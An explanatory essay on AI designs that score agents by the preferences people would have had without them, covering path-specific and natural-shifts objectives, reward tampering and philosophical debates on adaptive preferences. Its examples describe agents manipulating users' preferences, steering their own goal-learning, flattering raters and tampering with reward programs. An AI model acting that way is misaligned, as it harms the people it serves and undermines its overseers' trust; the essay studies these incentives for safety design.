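# Serving the preferences a person would have had: a cost of designs that stop AI agents from manipulating people

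## How an agent comes to be judged by preferences nobody now holds

An AI agent usually learns what to do from a score that is meant to rise when the people it serves get what they want. But the agent's behaviour can change what people want, so it can raise its score either by serving their wishes or by shifting those wishes towards something easier to serve. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that if designers call a system aligned whenever it satisfies the preferences people express, they cannot tell a system that respects human agency from one that has shaped what people want.

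One family of designs tries to prevent manipulation by scoring outcomes according to the preferences a person would have had if the agent had taken some default course, such as doing nothing. These are the person's *uninfluenced preferences*. Their *current preferences* are what they want now, whatever caused them to want it. With this scoring, the agent gains little or nothing by manipulating anyone. But it still affects people simply by being part of their lives, and the score doesn't account for how they change, so the agent can end up serving preferences that nobody holds.

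### A recommender that profits from predictable users

The usual example is a system that picks posts for a social media feed and is rewarded for clicks. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that a system that learns by trial and error changes the state of the world to get more reward. Here the relevant part of the world is the user's brain, so "it changes you in a way that makes you more predictable". A user with strong, settled tastes may click more reliably than one with mild, varied tastes. A platform may also have more material for some tastes than for others, as Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. The system can learn to shift users' tastes without anyone intending it, as long as the shift leads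 to more clicks and training rewards the system for results far enough in the future to include them.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, draw such situations as causal influence diagrams, which are sets of points joined by arrows. An arrow means "directly affects", and no chain of arrows leads back to its own start. Some points stand for the agent's decisions, some for its score, and the rest for whatever else matters. The diagram for the feed needs only three points, which stand for the posts, the user's opinion and the clicks. Posts affect clicks directly, because some posts suit the user better than others. Posts also affect the user's opinion, which in turn affects the clicks.

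That second route gives the system an *instrumental control incentive* on the user's opinion, meaning a reason to influence that opinion because doing so raises the score. Such an incentive can arise only where a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through the thing being influenced, to the score. Carey and colleagues give the example of a lecturer who cares about test results and must decide whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, which affects the results, so the lecturer can have an incentive to influence attendance. Illness among the students also affects the results, but the lecturer has no such incentive to influence it because the decision makes nobody ill.

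A chain of arrows shows that an incentive is possible, but the definition also requires a counterfactual test. The test assumes that the agent follows an optimal policy, and changes the user's opinion to what it would have been after a different post, while keeping the agent's actual post for every other purpose. If this changes the expected number of clicks, the agent's choice of post affects clicks through the user's opinion. For an incentive to exist, every optimal policy must have some situation and some alternative post for which this happens.

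Carey and colleagues also suggest a way to remove the incentive, which exists only if posts affect a user's opinions and those opinions affect the clicks the system is rewarded for. Designers can do little about the first effect, since people react to what they read. But they can remove the second by rewarding the system for *predicted* clicks, computed from a model of the user's original opinions, so that changing those opinions doesn't affect the score. The prediction model must also leave out the effect of earlier posts, and designers might achieve this by training it on users who each saw only one post.

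A diagram is good evidence about an agent's motives only if it represents the system correctly. *MONA* (2025), which proposes a training method that restricts how far ahead an agent optimises, still relies on the criterion to show which future states its agent has no reason to control. *Discovering Agents* (2022) gives more reason for doubt. It re-examines the recommender and finds that, on one plausible reading, the repaired system still adapts its posts to changes in how those posts influence the user.

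### Delicate state

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) turned the remedy into a general method. It should protect what they call *delicate states*, which are parts of the world that are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. The main example here is a person's preferences.

The method tries to remove the agent's incentive to influence delicate things, such as people's preferences, without rating which outcomes are better. Rewarding the agent for leaving people with good preferences would require someone to specify which preferences are good, and Farquhar and colleagues give several reasons why that may fail. There may be no proper ranking of the possible states, or it may be unethical to impose one. The designers may not be the right people to trust with the specification. In other cases, the law is an obstacle.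 An agent that deliberately moves a market price may be committing market manipulation, however well its designers specified the target.

This makes an agent safe only under a further condition, which Farquhar and colleagues call stability: actions not aimed at the delicate state must rarely harm it. They compare a stable but manipulable state to a puzzle box, which opens immediately when pressed in the right places but withstands fumbling and even use as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs might be somewhat like that. Users' tastes on a feed may not be, and in the researchers' simulated recommender those tastes drifted even when the posts were random.

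Stability is about harm, but a person's preferences can come to differ from those used to score the agent without any harm. Someone whom a feed has introduced to chamber music may be delighted with the change, but their uninfluenced preferences are still out of date.

### The path-specific objective

The method scores an action only by its effects that do not pass through the delicate state. Farquhar and colleagues call this a *path-specific objective*. In the calculation below, S is the ordinary part of the world, Z is the delicate part, *a* is the action under consideration and π is the policy the agent expects to follow afterwards.

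1. The designers choose a default action, written *ā*, to serve as the comparison.
2. In the model, they delete the arrows that lead from the agent's present and future actions to Z. They also delete the arrows from S to later values of Z, because an action could otherwise reach a person's preferences by a detour, for example through what their friends are reading.
3. Wherever the model needs a value for Z, they fill in Z(*ā*): the preferences that would have followed the default action, given the same chance events.
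4. The agent takes the action with the highest expected score in this altered model.

The quantity it maximises is

**U(π, Z(*ā*), *a*)**

In words, this is the total score if the agent does *a* now and follows π later, while the person's preferences develop as though it had done *ā*. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, apart from a constant, this equals the *path-specific effect* of the action, a concept from the computer scientist Judea Pearl that means the part of a cause's effect that passes along chosen causal paths. No chain of arrows in the altered model runs from the action to Z, so an agent that is optimal in that model has no instrumental control incentive on Z.

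The deletions exist only in the calculation, so the posts still reach the reader and the reader still changes. A path-specific agent chooses as if it could not affect anyone's preferences. It does not try to preserve them or to avoid affecting them, and Farquhar and colleagues say it may still affect them systematically as a side effect. The safeguard removes the agent's motive to influence preferences but not the influence itself. Because the score leaves out any changes that result, the preferences it uses can differ from the ones the reader now holds.

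Someone must also supply Z(*ā*), which nobody can observe once the agent has done something else. Beyond a single time step, experiments can't determine the path-specific effect without further assumptions, so designers use simulations or approximations. Farquhar and colleagues offer three *baselines*, which are assumptions designers can make about how the person would have developed.

| Baseline | How it fills in the preferences | When it is suitable |
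|---|---|---|
| Default policy | Simulates how the person would develop if a trusted policy were acting in place of the agent | The designers can simulate the whole system well |
| Assumed rule of drift | Applies a rule for how such preferences tend to develop from a given state | The designers know the usual direction of change |
| Frozen value | Holds the preferences at a recorded value | The designers can record that value and expect little change |

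They regard the default policy as the most principled choice and the other two as rules of thumb. Whichever the designers pick, the filled-in preferences must not depend on the action under evaluation, even indirectly. If the designers fill in the preferences that the agent's real conduct would produce, they are back to ordinary training, which gives the agent an incentive to manipulate people.

### The barging example

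Farquhar and colleagues illustrate how this happens with a toy world in which the delicate state is a person's position. An agent is trying to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long route is slow and earns little reward. The short route is quick, but a person is standing on it, beside a river. The agent can also push the person into the water.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
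|---|---|---|
| Long way | Reward 1; the episode ends | Reward 1; the episode ends |
| Short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10; the episode ends |
| Barge | Person goes into the river; reward 0 | Nothing happens |

A standard agent barges and then takes the short way, for a total of 0 + 10 = 10. The path-specific agent uses the frozen baseline, so in its calculation the person stays "on the path" whatever the agent does, and barging doesn't open the short way. The calculation therefore gives the short way a value of 0 and the long way a value of 1, so the agent takes the long way and earns 1.

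The loss of nine tenths of the reward is intended. The reward took no account of the person, so a high total did not show that the agent behaved well. Farquhar and colleagues check this with a second score that subtracts 11 for barging. Designers could write such a penalty for a world this simple, but not for something like political opinion. On the second score, the standard agent gets −1 and the path-specific agent gets 1.

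If the agent has a 10 per cent chance of taking a random action at each step, its average reward rises to 1.43. In most runs it still collects 1, but occasionally a random action pushes the person into the river, and the agent then deliberately takes the short way and collects 10. An average of 1.43 means this happens in about one run in twenty. With the penalty for barging included, the average is 0.9, a little below the careful agent's 1.

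The agent takes the short way because the person is already in the river when it makes its second decision. The calculation now holds the person's position at "in the river", so the short way is worth 10 and the agent has no reason to avoid it. It would do the same if the person had slipped in. Farquhar and colleagues count this flexibility as an advantage, since an agent that never took the short way would lose reward without helping anyone. This flexibility depends on reading the frozen value again at each decision.

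This behaviour seems more troubling when the example is a person whose tastes have changed rather than a pedestrian who has got wet. An agent of this kind will not try to change what someone likes, but it will take full advantage of a change that has already happened, including one it caused by accident. The score also gives it no reason to help the person reverse the change.

### The natural shifts objective

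Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the second main version of the idea in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They describe a person at time *t* by a cognitive state θₜ, which covers anything that affects how the person rates events, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. Each possible state θ has its own reward function Rθ, and the same event may get opposite ratings under two states. Designers must therefore decide which state's reward function to use.

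The *real-time objective* uses the state the person is actually in at each step. The *natural shifts objective* uses the state the person would have been in at that step if the agent had done nothing. The agent chooses the policy that maximises

**E[ Σₜ Σθ P(θₜ = θ | the agent does nothing) × Rθ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]**

Here sₜ is the state of the outside world, aₜ is the agent's action, and sₜ₊₁ is the world's next state. The inner sum covers every cognitive state the person might have reached without the agent. It weights the rating the person would give what happened in each cognitive state by how probable that state would have been. The outer sum adds these weighted ratings across steps, and E is the average over the ways events might turn out.

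Suppose an assistant plans a man's dinners, and the recipes it chose for their price have gradually made him a vegetarian. He now rates a meat dinner at 0 and a vegetable dinner at 6. Had the assistant done nothing, there is a 75% chance that he would still be a keen meat eater, who rates the two at 5 and 2, and a 25% chance that he would have become a vegetarian anyway. If he eats whatever arrives, meat scores higher under the natural shifts objective, with 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 0 = 3.75 against 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 6 = 3 for vegetables. Under the real-time objective, vegetables score higher, 6 to 0.

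When designers are unsure how someone would have developed, the score is based on an average over several people that person might have become. With the invented numbers used here, the average ratings are 3.75 and 3, which none of those alternative people would give.

### Past preferences and uninfluenced preferences

People often describe these designs as loyal to "the original person", which conflates two kinds of preferences. *Past preferences* are what the person wanted at some earlier time, such as the day someone switched the agent on. *Uninfluenced preferences* are what the person would want today had the agent behaved otherwise, and perhaps nobody has ever held them.

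An agent cannot change its goal by influencing the person now if that goal comes from the preferences the person had at the start, or from those they would have had without the agent's influence. Designers can record the initial preferences by asking, but they must always infer the uninfluenced ones. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) accept that inference in order to stop agents from steering what they learn about their goals. Their running example is a child who settles on a career by asking one parent, and can in effect choose the career by choosing which parent to ask. They propose a reward function that depends on what would have happened if the agent had not acted. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) had already proposed a similar score, based on what the reward function would have been if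 the agent had followed a safe policy.

A person's past preferences and uninfluenced preferences are the same on the day they start using an agent. The two diverge as soon as the person would have changed without the agent, and people's preferences do change. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a study of how people's moral preferences shift over time, attributes some of the instability to participants who were still learning their own preferences as they made decisions. Suppose someone starts using an assistant at twenty and is now thirty. Their past preferences are the ones they held at twenty, while their uninfluenced preferences are the ones they would hold now after ten years of work, friendships and disappointments without the assistant. An agent that serves the past preferences holds the person to youthful opinions they would have dropped anyway. An agent that serves the uninfluenced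 preferences avoids this problem but relies on a life history that didn't happen.

The choice of baseline determines whether the agent serves a person's past preferences or the ones they would have had without its influence. If designers freeze preferences at their first-day values, the agent serves past preferences, even if the designers meant those values as a stand-in for uninfluenced ones. If they instead use a default policy or a rule for how preferences drift, they are trying to estimate uninfluenced preferences directly and must define "uninfluenced". In their recommender paper, Carroll and colleagues would ideally ask how users' tastes would evolve if they could see and absorb all the available content. No such users exist, so they substitute users who see a random selection. Tastes formed by random posts are a strange choice for a person's true preferences, and Carroll and colleagues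 offer them only as an approximation to having no recommender. They also score their system separately on users' initial preferences, which makes sense only if those can differ from the uninfluenced ones.

### Wrong values and wrong predictions

When the score rests on preferences that the person does not hold, two things can go wrong.

The *valuing error* is to rate outcomes by the wrong preferences. The assistant knows that its user will be served meat, and counts this as good because he would have liked meat if the assistant had not changed his diet. Much of the dispute is about whether this is an error. It is one according to the user's current preferences, but someone who thinks the assistant should not have changed his diet may answer that the preferences he would have had should take priority.

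The *predicting error* is to forecast a person's behaviour from preferences they do not hold, which is a mistake whichever preferences should count. It arises in the third step of the path-specific calculation, where Farquhar and colleagues put Z(*ā*) into every part of the model that takes Z as an input. Those parts include the score, but also what the person clicks on, buys, eats or turns up to, since these depend on their preferences too. The calculation therefore has the rest of the world evolve as if the person had not changed.

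Suppose the assistant works this way for a user who has become a vegetarian, using a baseline in which he still eats meat. It buys steak for the week and predicts that he will eat it. He leaves it in the refrigerator, goes without dinner, and throws the spoiled steak out on Friday. The plan serves neither his current preferences nor the ones he would have had as a meat eater, because the assistant was wrong about what he would do.

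The natural shifts objective does not build in this mistake, because it averages over what actually happens under the agent's policy, including what the real person does, and takes only the rating from the alternative person. An assistant scored this way can foresee that the steak will go to waste and rate the plan lower. The recommender score of Carroll and colleagues has the same structure. The actual, influenced user picks an item from the feed, and the score values that item by the preferences the user would otherwise have had.

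Accurate prediction also has a drawback. If the man's real preferences determine whether the steak gets eaten, and the score depends on whether it gets eaten, then the assistant's actions can again affect its score through his preferences. The assistant could raise its score by talking him back into eating meat. Carroll and colleagues list undesirable influence among the remaining weaknesses of the natural shifts objective, including influence that leads a person away from how they would have developed alone. The path-specific objective removes that incentive by not modelling the real man's behaviour.

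Designers can avoid this choice only if the delicate state has no effect on the rest of the world except through the score. Farquhar and colleagues observe that researchers studying reward tampering often assume this about the agent's reward function. The assumption may be reasonable when the reward function is a file on a computer, but it is false for human preferences, because people act on what they want.

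## The case for judging an agent by the preferences people would have had without it

An agent that serves the preferences people would have had without it may buy steak for someone who has become a vegetarian. The main reason to accept that risk is that the agent helped to produce the person's current preferences. If the agent were scored on how satisfied the person is, it could score well by changing what satisfies them.

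Approval is evidence of good service only if bad service would have made it less likely. A restaurant's regular customers are evidence that its food is good, because people seldom go back to bad restaurants. If the restaurant could make people enjoy whatever it cooked, their return would not be evidence of good food. Few agents have that much power over anyone, so approval is usually still some evidence of good service. It is weaker evidence the more easily the agent could have obtained it without serving the person well.

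Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the point with an envelope. Suppose people tell a new agent to pursue whatever goal someone sealed in an envelope an hour ago. The agent can't change that goal, so it can only find out what it is. If they instead tell it to pursue whatever goal the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write the note itself. They could also tell it to pursue the goal that someone would have written in the next hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still put its own note in the envelope, but that note gives it no information about what would otherwise have been there.

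Their simulations, based on the child who asks a parent about careers, show what can happen without this protection. The agent can collect money, worth 10 if banking is the right career, or a stethoscope, worth 1 if medicine is. Each move lowers its score by 0.1. Until the agent asks a parent, its score is an average over the two careers. When both parents would say "doctor", an ordinary agent learns not to ask. It goes straight to the money and scores 4.9, although by the parents' standard it would score −0.1. An agent scored on what the mother would have said collects the stethoscope and scores 0.9.

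An agent that can steer its own goal may even choose an action that is worse by every standard it might adopt. Suppose that the mother would say "banker", the father would say "doctor", and the agent loses one point for asking the mother, whichever career is right. Asking the father is then better whether the right career is banker or doctor. The agent still asks the mother, because it would get 10 − 1 = 9 points as a banker and only 1 as a doctor.

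Chatbot training has a similar weakness. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers after reading them, and developers train the model towards the answers those people preferred. In a 2024 paper on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues liken this to scoring an agent by the preferences people end up with. They warn that a model may learn to win approval by flattering people, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

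### Bob and the conspiracy content

The same paper contains the clearest example of the problem. At each step, an AI system can show a man called Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. The content makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step. If the system does nothing, he keeps his original outlook or returns to it. Bob rates the two actions differently depending on his outlook:

| Bob's outlook | Show conspiracy content | Do nothing |
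|---|---|---|
| Original | −100 | 10 |
| Conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

With his original outlook, Bob wants the system never to show him this content, even if he were to become a believer. As a believer, he wants it always to show him the content, even if he were to stop believing. Carroll and colleagues call such a case *normatively ambiguous*, meaning that no policy is best by all the outlooks the person could come to have. Over three steps, starting from Bob's original outlook, the totals are:

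| Whose ratings count | Always show the content | Leave Bob alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step (real-time objective) | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 |
| Bob as he ends up | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 |
| Bob as he would have been (natural shifts objective) | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 |

Under the real-time objective, the system scores −100 at the step when it shows Bob the content that converts him, and 100 at every later step. Over two steps, leaving him alone is better, with a total of 20 compared with 0 for showing the content. Converting him scores higher from three steps onwards. With one decision a day for a year, converting him would score 36,300 and leaving him alone 3,650. If the system is scored by the preferences Bob ends up with, converting him scores higher even when there is only one step.

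The natural shifts objective gives the opposite result however long the system runs. Without the system, Bob would have kept his original outlook, so the objective uses that outlook to rate every step. The system gains nothing by converting him, and each further piece of conspiracy content lowers the total by another 100.

The incentive to convert people doesn't depend on Bob's particular numbers. Carroll and colleagues consider cases in which a person has two possible outlooks, events are predictable and a change of outlook is permanent. They prove that if the best average rating available after the change is higher than the best available without it, the real-time objective will favour the change whenever the agent plans far enough ahead.

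A defender of the real-time objective can reply that Bob is better off as a believer because 100 is more than 30. But that total combines ratings Bob gave under two conflicting outlooks. The reply assumes that what is good for a person is a sum over time, and that a point from Bob the believer is worth the same as a point from Bob as he was. Philosophers dispute both assumptions. The natural shifts objective also adds ratings over time, but in this example it doesn't need the second assumption, because every rating comes from one outlook. It does need that assumption when designers are unsure how someone would have developed and average over several possibilities, as with the man who might have become a vegetarian anyway.

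Another reply is that if Bob minds conversion so much, he should rate it lower than −100. To protect himself over three steps, he would have to rate it below −170, and over a year of daily decisions, below −32,750. Carroll and colleagues point out that the believer could then raise his ratings in response, and the two could keep escalating without end.

In this example, judging the agent by the preferences Bob held at the start would have protected him equally well. The two approaches differ if he is already a believer when someone switches the system on, because he would lose his belief after one step if left alone. An agent that serves his past preferences keeps showing him the content and, if he loses his belief, works to restore it. The natural shifts objective uses the rating he would give as a believer for the first step and the rating he would give with his original outlook for the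 next two. The best policy under that objective is to show him the content once and stop, for a total of 100 + 10 + 10 = 120.

Carroll and colleagues say that, in their own judgement, the desirable outcome is to leave Bob alone. But they show that the same numbers also fit a case in which many people would welcome the influence.

### Why the safeguarded feed shows cats

Most people have a firm opinion about whether an agent should turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Judging the agent by the preferences Bob would have had without it also has to work where nobody has a firm opinion, such as on whether Bob should like pandas.

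Suppose a feed chooses a sequence of five posts, and the reader has to click on each one to be offered the next. The reader clicks on a cat post with probability 50%. A first panda post is less attractive, at 40%, but anyone who reads it becomes so fond of pandas that they click on every panda post after it. If the reader doesn't click, they leave the site. The expected numbers of clicks are:

| Sequence | Reader's opinions change as they really would | Reader keeps their original opinions |
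|---|---|---|
| Five cat posts | 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 + 0.03125 ≈ 0.97 | ≈ 0.97 |
| Five panda posts | 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 2 | 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + 0.0256 + 0.01024 ≈ 0.66 |

A feed that maximises actual clicks shows pandas. It loses 60% of its readers at the first post, but the other 40% click five times each. If the feed is instead scored on the reader's original opinions, every panda post counts at the original 40%, so cats are the better choice at every position. Pandas get more actual clicks only because they change the reader, and the safeguarded score excludes the effect of that change.

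The view's second main attraction is that nobody has to judge the preferences themselves, for example by deciding whether it is bad to be fond of pandas. Farquhar and colleagues call writing down which preferences are desirable an "unenviable task". They gave a corrected score for the barging example but not for their simulated recommender, because they didn't know what a good outcome for users' preferences would be.

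Designers still have to make some value judgements. They choose which parts of the world to treat as delicate and which default course to compare the agent with, and they judge that uninfluenced preferences matter more than current ones. But they don't have to rank conspiracy theories, political opinions or animals. The drawback of this neutrality is that someone who would have become a conspiracy theorist anyway gets an agent that serves a conspiracy theorist's preferences.

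The safeguard also doesn't guarantee that readers see cats. If the first panda post had a 60% chance of a click, pandas would get more expected clicks under the reader's original opinions too, about 1.38 compared with 0.97 for cats. The feed would then show pandas, and its readers would become panda enthusiasts as a side effect.

The example also assumes that the system can separate a reader's fondness for pandas from everything else that comes with reading about them. In the feed's data, everyone who has grown fond of pandas has also just read a panda post. If the model that predicts clicks attributes the later clicks to the reading and not to the fondness, filling in the reader's original opinion leaves the panda sequence's score at 2. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this kind of problem for delicate states that are statistically tied to the score.

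### Where the designs came from

The designs began as a way to protect an agent's own machinery. Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, formalised Chris Olah's idea of an agent that maximises its reward signal but ignores any effect its actions have through the program that computes the signal, and so has no reason to rewrite that program. The agent still took its expectations about the ignored channel from its own policy, with odd results. In one example, where the channel is a shutdown button, the only solution is for the agent to choose at random between shutting down and making paperclips. *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* proposed, in response, another way to remove a variable from the agent's reasoning. Next came the safe-policy score in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, which, under stated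 assumptions, leaves the agent only one reason to influence its actual reward function, namely to learn more about what that function would have been under the safe policy. Armstrong and colleagues showed that the same device can put any process for learning goals beyond the agent's influence, though people then can't correct the goal while the agent is running. Farquhar and colleagues later treated all these proposals, apart from the brief note, as special cases of their path-specific method.

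### Sour grapes

Philosophers had doubts about satisfied preferences long before anyone designed such agents. Jon Elster named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox isn't frustrated, because he no longer wants the grapes, but that is little reason to think it was good for them to be out of his reach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes "adaptive preference formation" as people unconsciously fitting their choices and preferences to oppressive social conditions. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum writes of malnourished women in rural India without a reliable supply of clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they didn't seem to see this as a reason to protest.

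In these cases the conditions that limit people's lives have also shaped what they want, so their contentment can't justify the conditions. A feed with plenty of conspiracy content and little else can similarly shape what its users want. It does better with users who want conspiracy content, and once it has produced such users, they will be pleased with it. The problem extends to consent, which Enoch (2020) discusses together with autonomy and adaptive preferences in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*. When Bob the believer agrees to see more conspiracy content, his agreement comes from the outlook that the system gave him.

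But only Elster's remedy, which is to examine how a preference came about, suits these designs. Nussbaum's is to compare people's lives with a list of things that everyone should be able to do and be, such as living in good health, and designers hoped to avoid writing that kind of list.

Nussbaum's example is also a problem for a baseline in which the agent does nothing. If nothing else had reached those women, their preferences without the agent would have been the adapted ones. An agent that told them what clean water does for children's health would still be judged by preferences formed without that knowledge. Adaptive preferences give good reason to distrust satisfaction that an agent has produced, but they don't show that the preferences people would have had without the agent are any more trustworthy.

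### Desires nobody chose

Some theories of autonomy go further and hold that whether a desire is a person's own depends on its history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes autonomy, in its simplest form, as being directed by considerations and desires that are not simply imposed from outside. The philosopher John Christman proposed a more exact test. Roughly, a desire is someone's own if they didn't resist the way it developed, or wouldn't have if they had paid attention, and if they were able to reflect on that process reasonably and without interference.

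If Bob's original ratings are a guide, he would have resisted the process that gave him a taste for conspiracy content, so that taste fails this test. The panda reader's new preference probably passes, because most people wouldn't mind learning that one post had made them fond of pandas. The natural shifts objective, however, excludes both changes from the score because the agent caused both. So theories of this kind support the view in cases like Bob's, but they don't justify ignoring every preference that an agent has affected.

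One objection is that people don't choose their parents, their first language or the advertisements they grow up with, yet all of these shape what they want. If an unchosen cause makes a desire inauthentic, hardly any desire is authentic. Bob's original outlook also had causes, which may have included television.

The objection succeeds against anyone who claims that the preferences people would have had without the agent are their true ones, because every other influence would still have shaped them. The argument from evidence doesn't need that claim. It requires only that the agent being judged not change the standard it is judged by. A mark scheme also has a history and may contain mistakes, but a teacher still shouldn't let exam candidates rewrite it. Designers can likewise refuse to let an agent's own influence raise its score without assuming that the influence of parents or television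 was any better.

A harder version of the objection arises when the safeguard works. If an agent has no motive to change what people want, any changes it still causes are accidental, like those caused by a neighbour or a book. There then seems to be no reason to suspect manipulation and ignore people's current preferences, so the agent might as well serve them. But if its score depended on those preferences, the agent would again have a reason to change them. Designers therefore have to decide in advance that the score will ignore every change the agent causes, including accidental ones.

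Some legal rules remove temptation in the same way. English law generally cancels a gift in a will to anyone who witnessed the will, whether or not the witness pressured the person who made it. Honest witnesses therefore lose their gifts along with dishonest ones. With an AI agent designed this way, the loss falls on the people it is supposed to serve.

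## The case for serving the person as they are now

When an assistant serves the preferences a person would have had, the actual person bears the loss, and only he can object to it. If an assistant keeps buying steak for a vegetarian, he pays for it, throws it away and complains. The meat eater he would otherwise have been doesn't exist, so he can't eat the steak, consent to the arrangement or tell the designers that they guessed his tastes wrongly.

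The intuition behind the real-time objective, as Carroll and colleagues put it, is that only the current self should judge each moment, because "they are the one experiencing that moment". Serving current preferences also fits how people normally treat one another. A surgeon who has talked a patient out of an operation may not then perform it on the grounds that the patient would have agreed without the conversation. The patient's refusal counts even though the surgeon helped bring it about.

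### Derek the poet

Carroll and colleagues adapt the view's best example from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if poetry wouldn't make him happy, but he does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him to start. If he becomes a poet, he will dislike the life and rate it at −10 per step.

Without the assistant, Derek would never have tried poetry and would have kept his ambition. His uninfluenced preferences therefore rank being a poet highest at every step, however miserable the real Derek becomes. To complete the example with invented numbers, suppose that the ambitious Derek rates each step as a poet at 10, and that ordinary life rates 0. Over ten steps, the first of which he judges while still ambitious, the totals are:

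| Whose ratings count | Urge Derek to be a poet | Leave him alone |
|---|---|---|
| Derek as he would have been (natural shifts objective) | 10 × 10 = 100 | 0 |
| Derek as he is at each step (real-time objective) | 10 − (9 × 10) = −80 | 0 |

Under the natural shifts objective, the assistant scores best by pushing Derek into poetry and keeping him there. Even if it predicts his unhappiness perfectly, that unhappiness doesn't count toward its score. Carroll and colleagues point out that an agent serving someone's initial preferences can leave them arbitrarily dissatisfied, and in Derek's case the natural shifts objective leads to the same policy as serving his initial preferences.

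The assistant gains nothing from Derek's dislike of poetry, which is only a side effect of making him a poet. In another of their examples, the agent gets its result by changing the person's preferences. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than his target. An agent serving his original preferences does best by making him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three and drinks two. Charlie with his original preferences would rate that result at 0, up from −1, but the actual Charlie, who now worries and misses his new target, rates it at −5.

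Derek's case also shows that defenders of current preferences must hold that each stretch of a life should be judged by the preferences the person has during it, rather than that an agent should do whatever someone wants at the moment of choice. Before he starts writing, Derek wants to be a poet, so an agent that looks only one step ahead will encourage him. An agent with the real-time objective won't, because it takes into account the ratings he will give later.

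### Judging a life from the inside

The philosopher Krister Bykvist defends a principle of this kind. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, considers someone who will prefer being single if they marry and prefer being married if they stay single. He represents such cases with a grid of ratings, in which positive numbers mean that the person favours a life and negative numbers that they disfavour it. One of his grids fits the example like this:

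| | Rating of married life | Rating of single life |
|---|---|---|
| The person, if they marry | −2 | 0 |
| The person, if they stay single | 8 | 6 |

Suppose a matchmaking agent is deciding whether to find this person a spouse, and without it they would stay single. Their uninfluenced preferences rate marriage at 8 and single life at 6, so an agent serving those preferences would find them a spouse. Bykvist would instead compare the −2 they would give marriage if married with the 6 they would give single life if single, which makes single life better. He argues that how someone would have felt about a life they never led is irrelevant to how good that life is for them. In *Prudence for changing selves* (Bykvist, 2006), he had already drawn the same conclusion about what people ought to do for their own sake.

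A simpler theory, *actualism*, counts only the preferences that someone really has. Bykvist rejects it because it can't guide a choice that will change those preferences. His example is a philosopher who can take a post in Oxford or become a folk fiddler in Sweden, and who will come to prefer whichever life they choose. Under actualism, the life they choose will be the better one, so they would need to know what they were going to do before they could work out what they should do. An agent advising them would have the same problem, since either recommendation would turn out to be correct if they followed it.

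Bykvist's method avoids this by rating every available life before anyone chooses. Those ratings are hypothetical too, but if a life comes about, somebody will actually hold the rating attached to it. Uninfluenced preferences have no such link to the life they are used to judge, because the agent applies them to outcomes in which the person has changed.

The method can compare −2 with 6 only if a married person's ratings and a single person's ratings lie on one scale. The real-time objective relies on the same contested assumption. Bykvist also stipulates that all the preferences in his grids are already rational, autonomous and authentic. His argument therefore applies to Derek, who discovers that he dislikes being a poet, but it leaves open whether to trust Bob's ratings after a feed has made him a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues raise a similar doubt about the 2006 article,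 which they read as relying on the judgement of future selves who may have been unduly influenced.

### Desires people have outgrown

Philosophers have argued for longer about desires a person once had and has since lost. If even those don't matter, it is hard to see why desires nobody ever had should matter.

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt imagines a six-year-old who wants to celebrate his fiftieth birthday with a roller-coaster ride. Nobody planning for the boy's lifelong welfare would give this wish much attention. Brandt also describes a sceptic who for most of his life wants no priest at his deathbed, but asks for one as he is dying. It isn't obvious how to add up such conflicting desires, and Brandt concluded that happiness was a better measure of welfare than the satisfaction of desires.

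Parfit found past desires harder to dismiss. He describes having wanted, when young, to be a poet, and this desire was not conditional on his continuing to have it. Later he lost the desire without deciding that poetry was any less worthwhile. Few people would think the old desire gives him a reason to write poems now. But Parfit was attacking the theory that a rational person should care equally about every part of their life. Anyone who holds that theory and counts future desires must explain why past ones don't count.

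The condition Parfit mentions separates two kinds of case. Most people who want to swim this afternoon want to only if they will still feel like it then. Ideals lack this condition, as in Bykvist's example of wanting to be honest and healthy in the future even if one has become dishonest and lazy by then. Derek's ambition looks like an ideal, since he wants to be a poet whether or not it makes him happy. Someone who thinks ideals keep their authority after a person gives them up can therefore say that the assistant is right to push him, although he will later be unhappy for the sake of a goal he no longer has.

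Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, defends a role for past desires against a later paper by Bykvist, which applies his method to different periods of one life. Suppose a young woman rates her adventurous youth at 10 and the quiet old age ahead of her at −5. When she is old, she rates the quiet life at 7 and her past adventures at −3. On Bykvist's account, her well-being is 10 in youth and 7 in old age, because only her attitude to the period she is living through counts. Moreno replies that if the young woman really minds how her later life will go, that makes her youth worse, and one reasonable way of measuring her well-being in youth gives 10 − 5 = 5.

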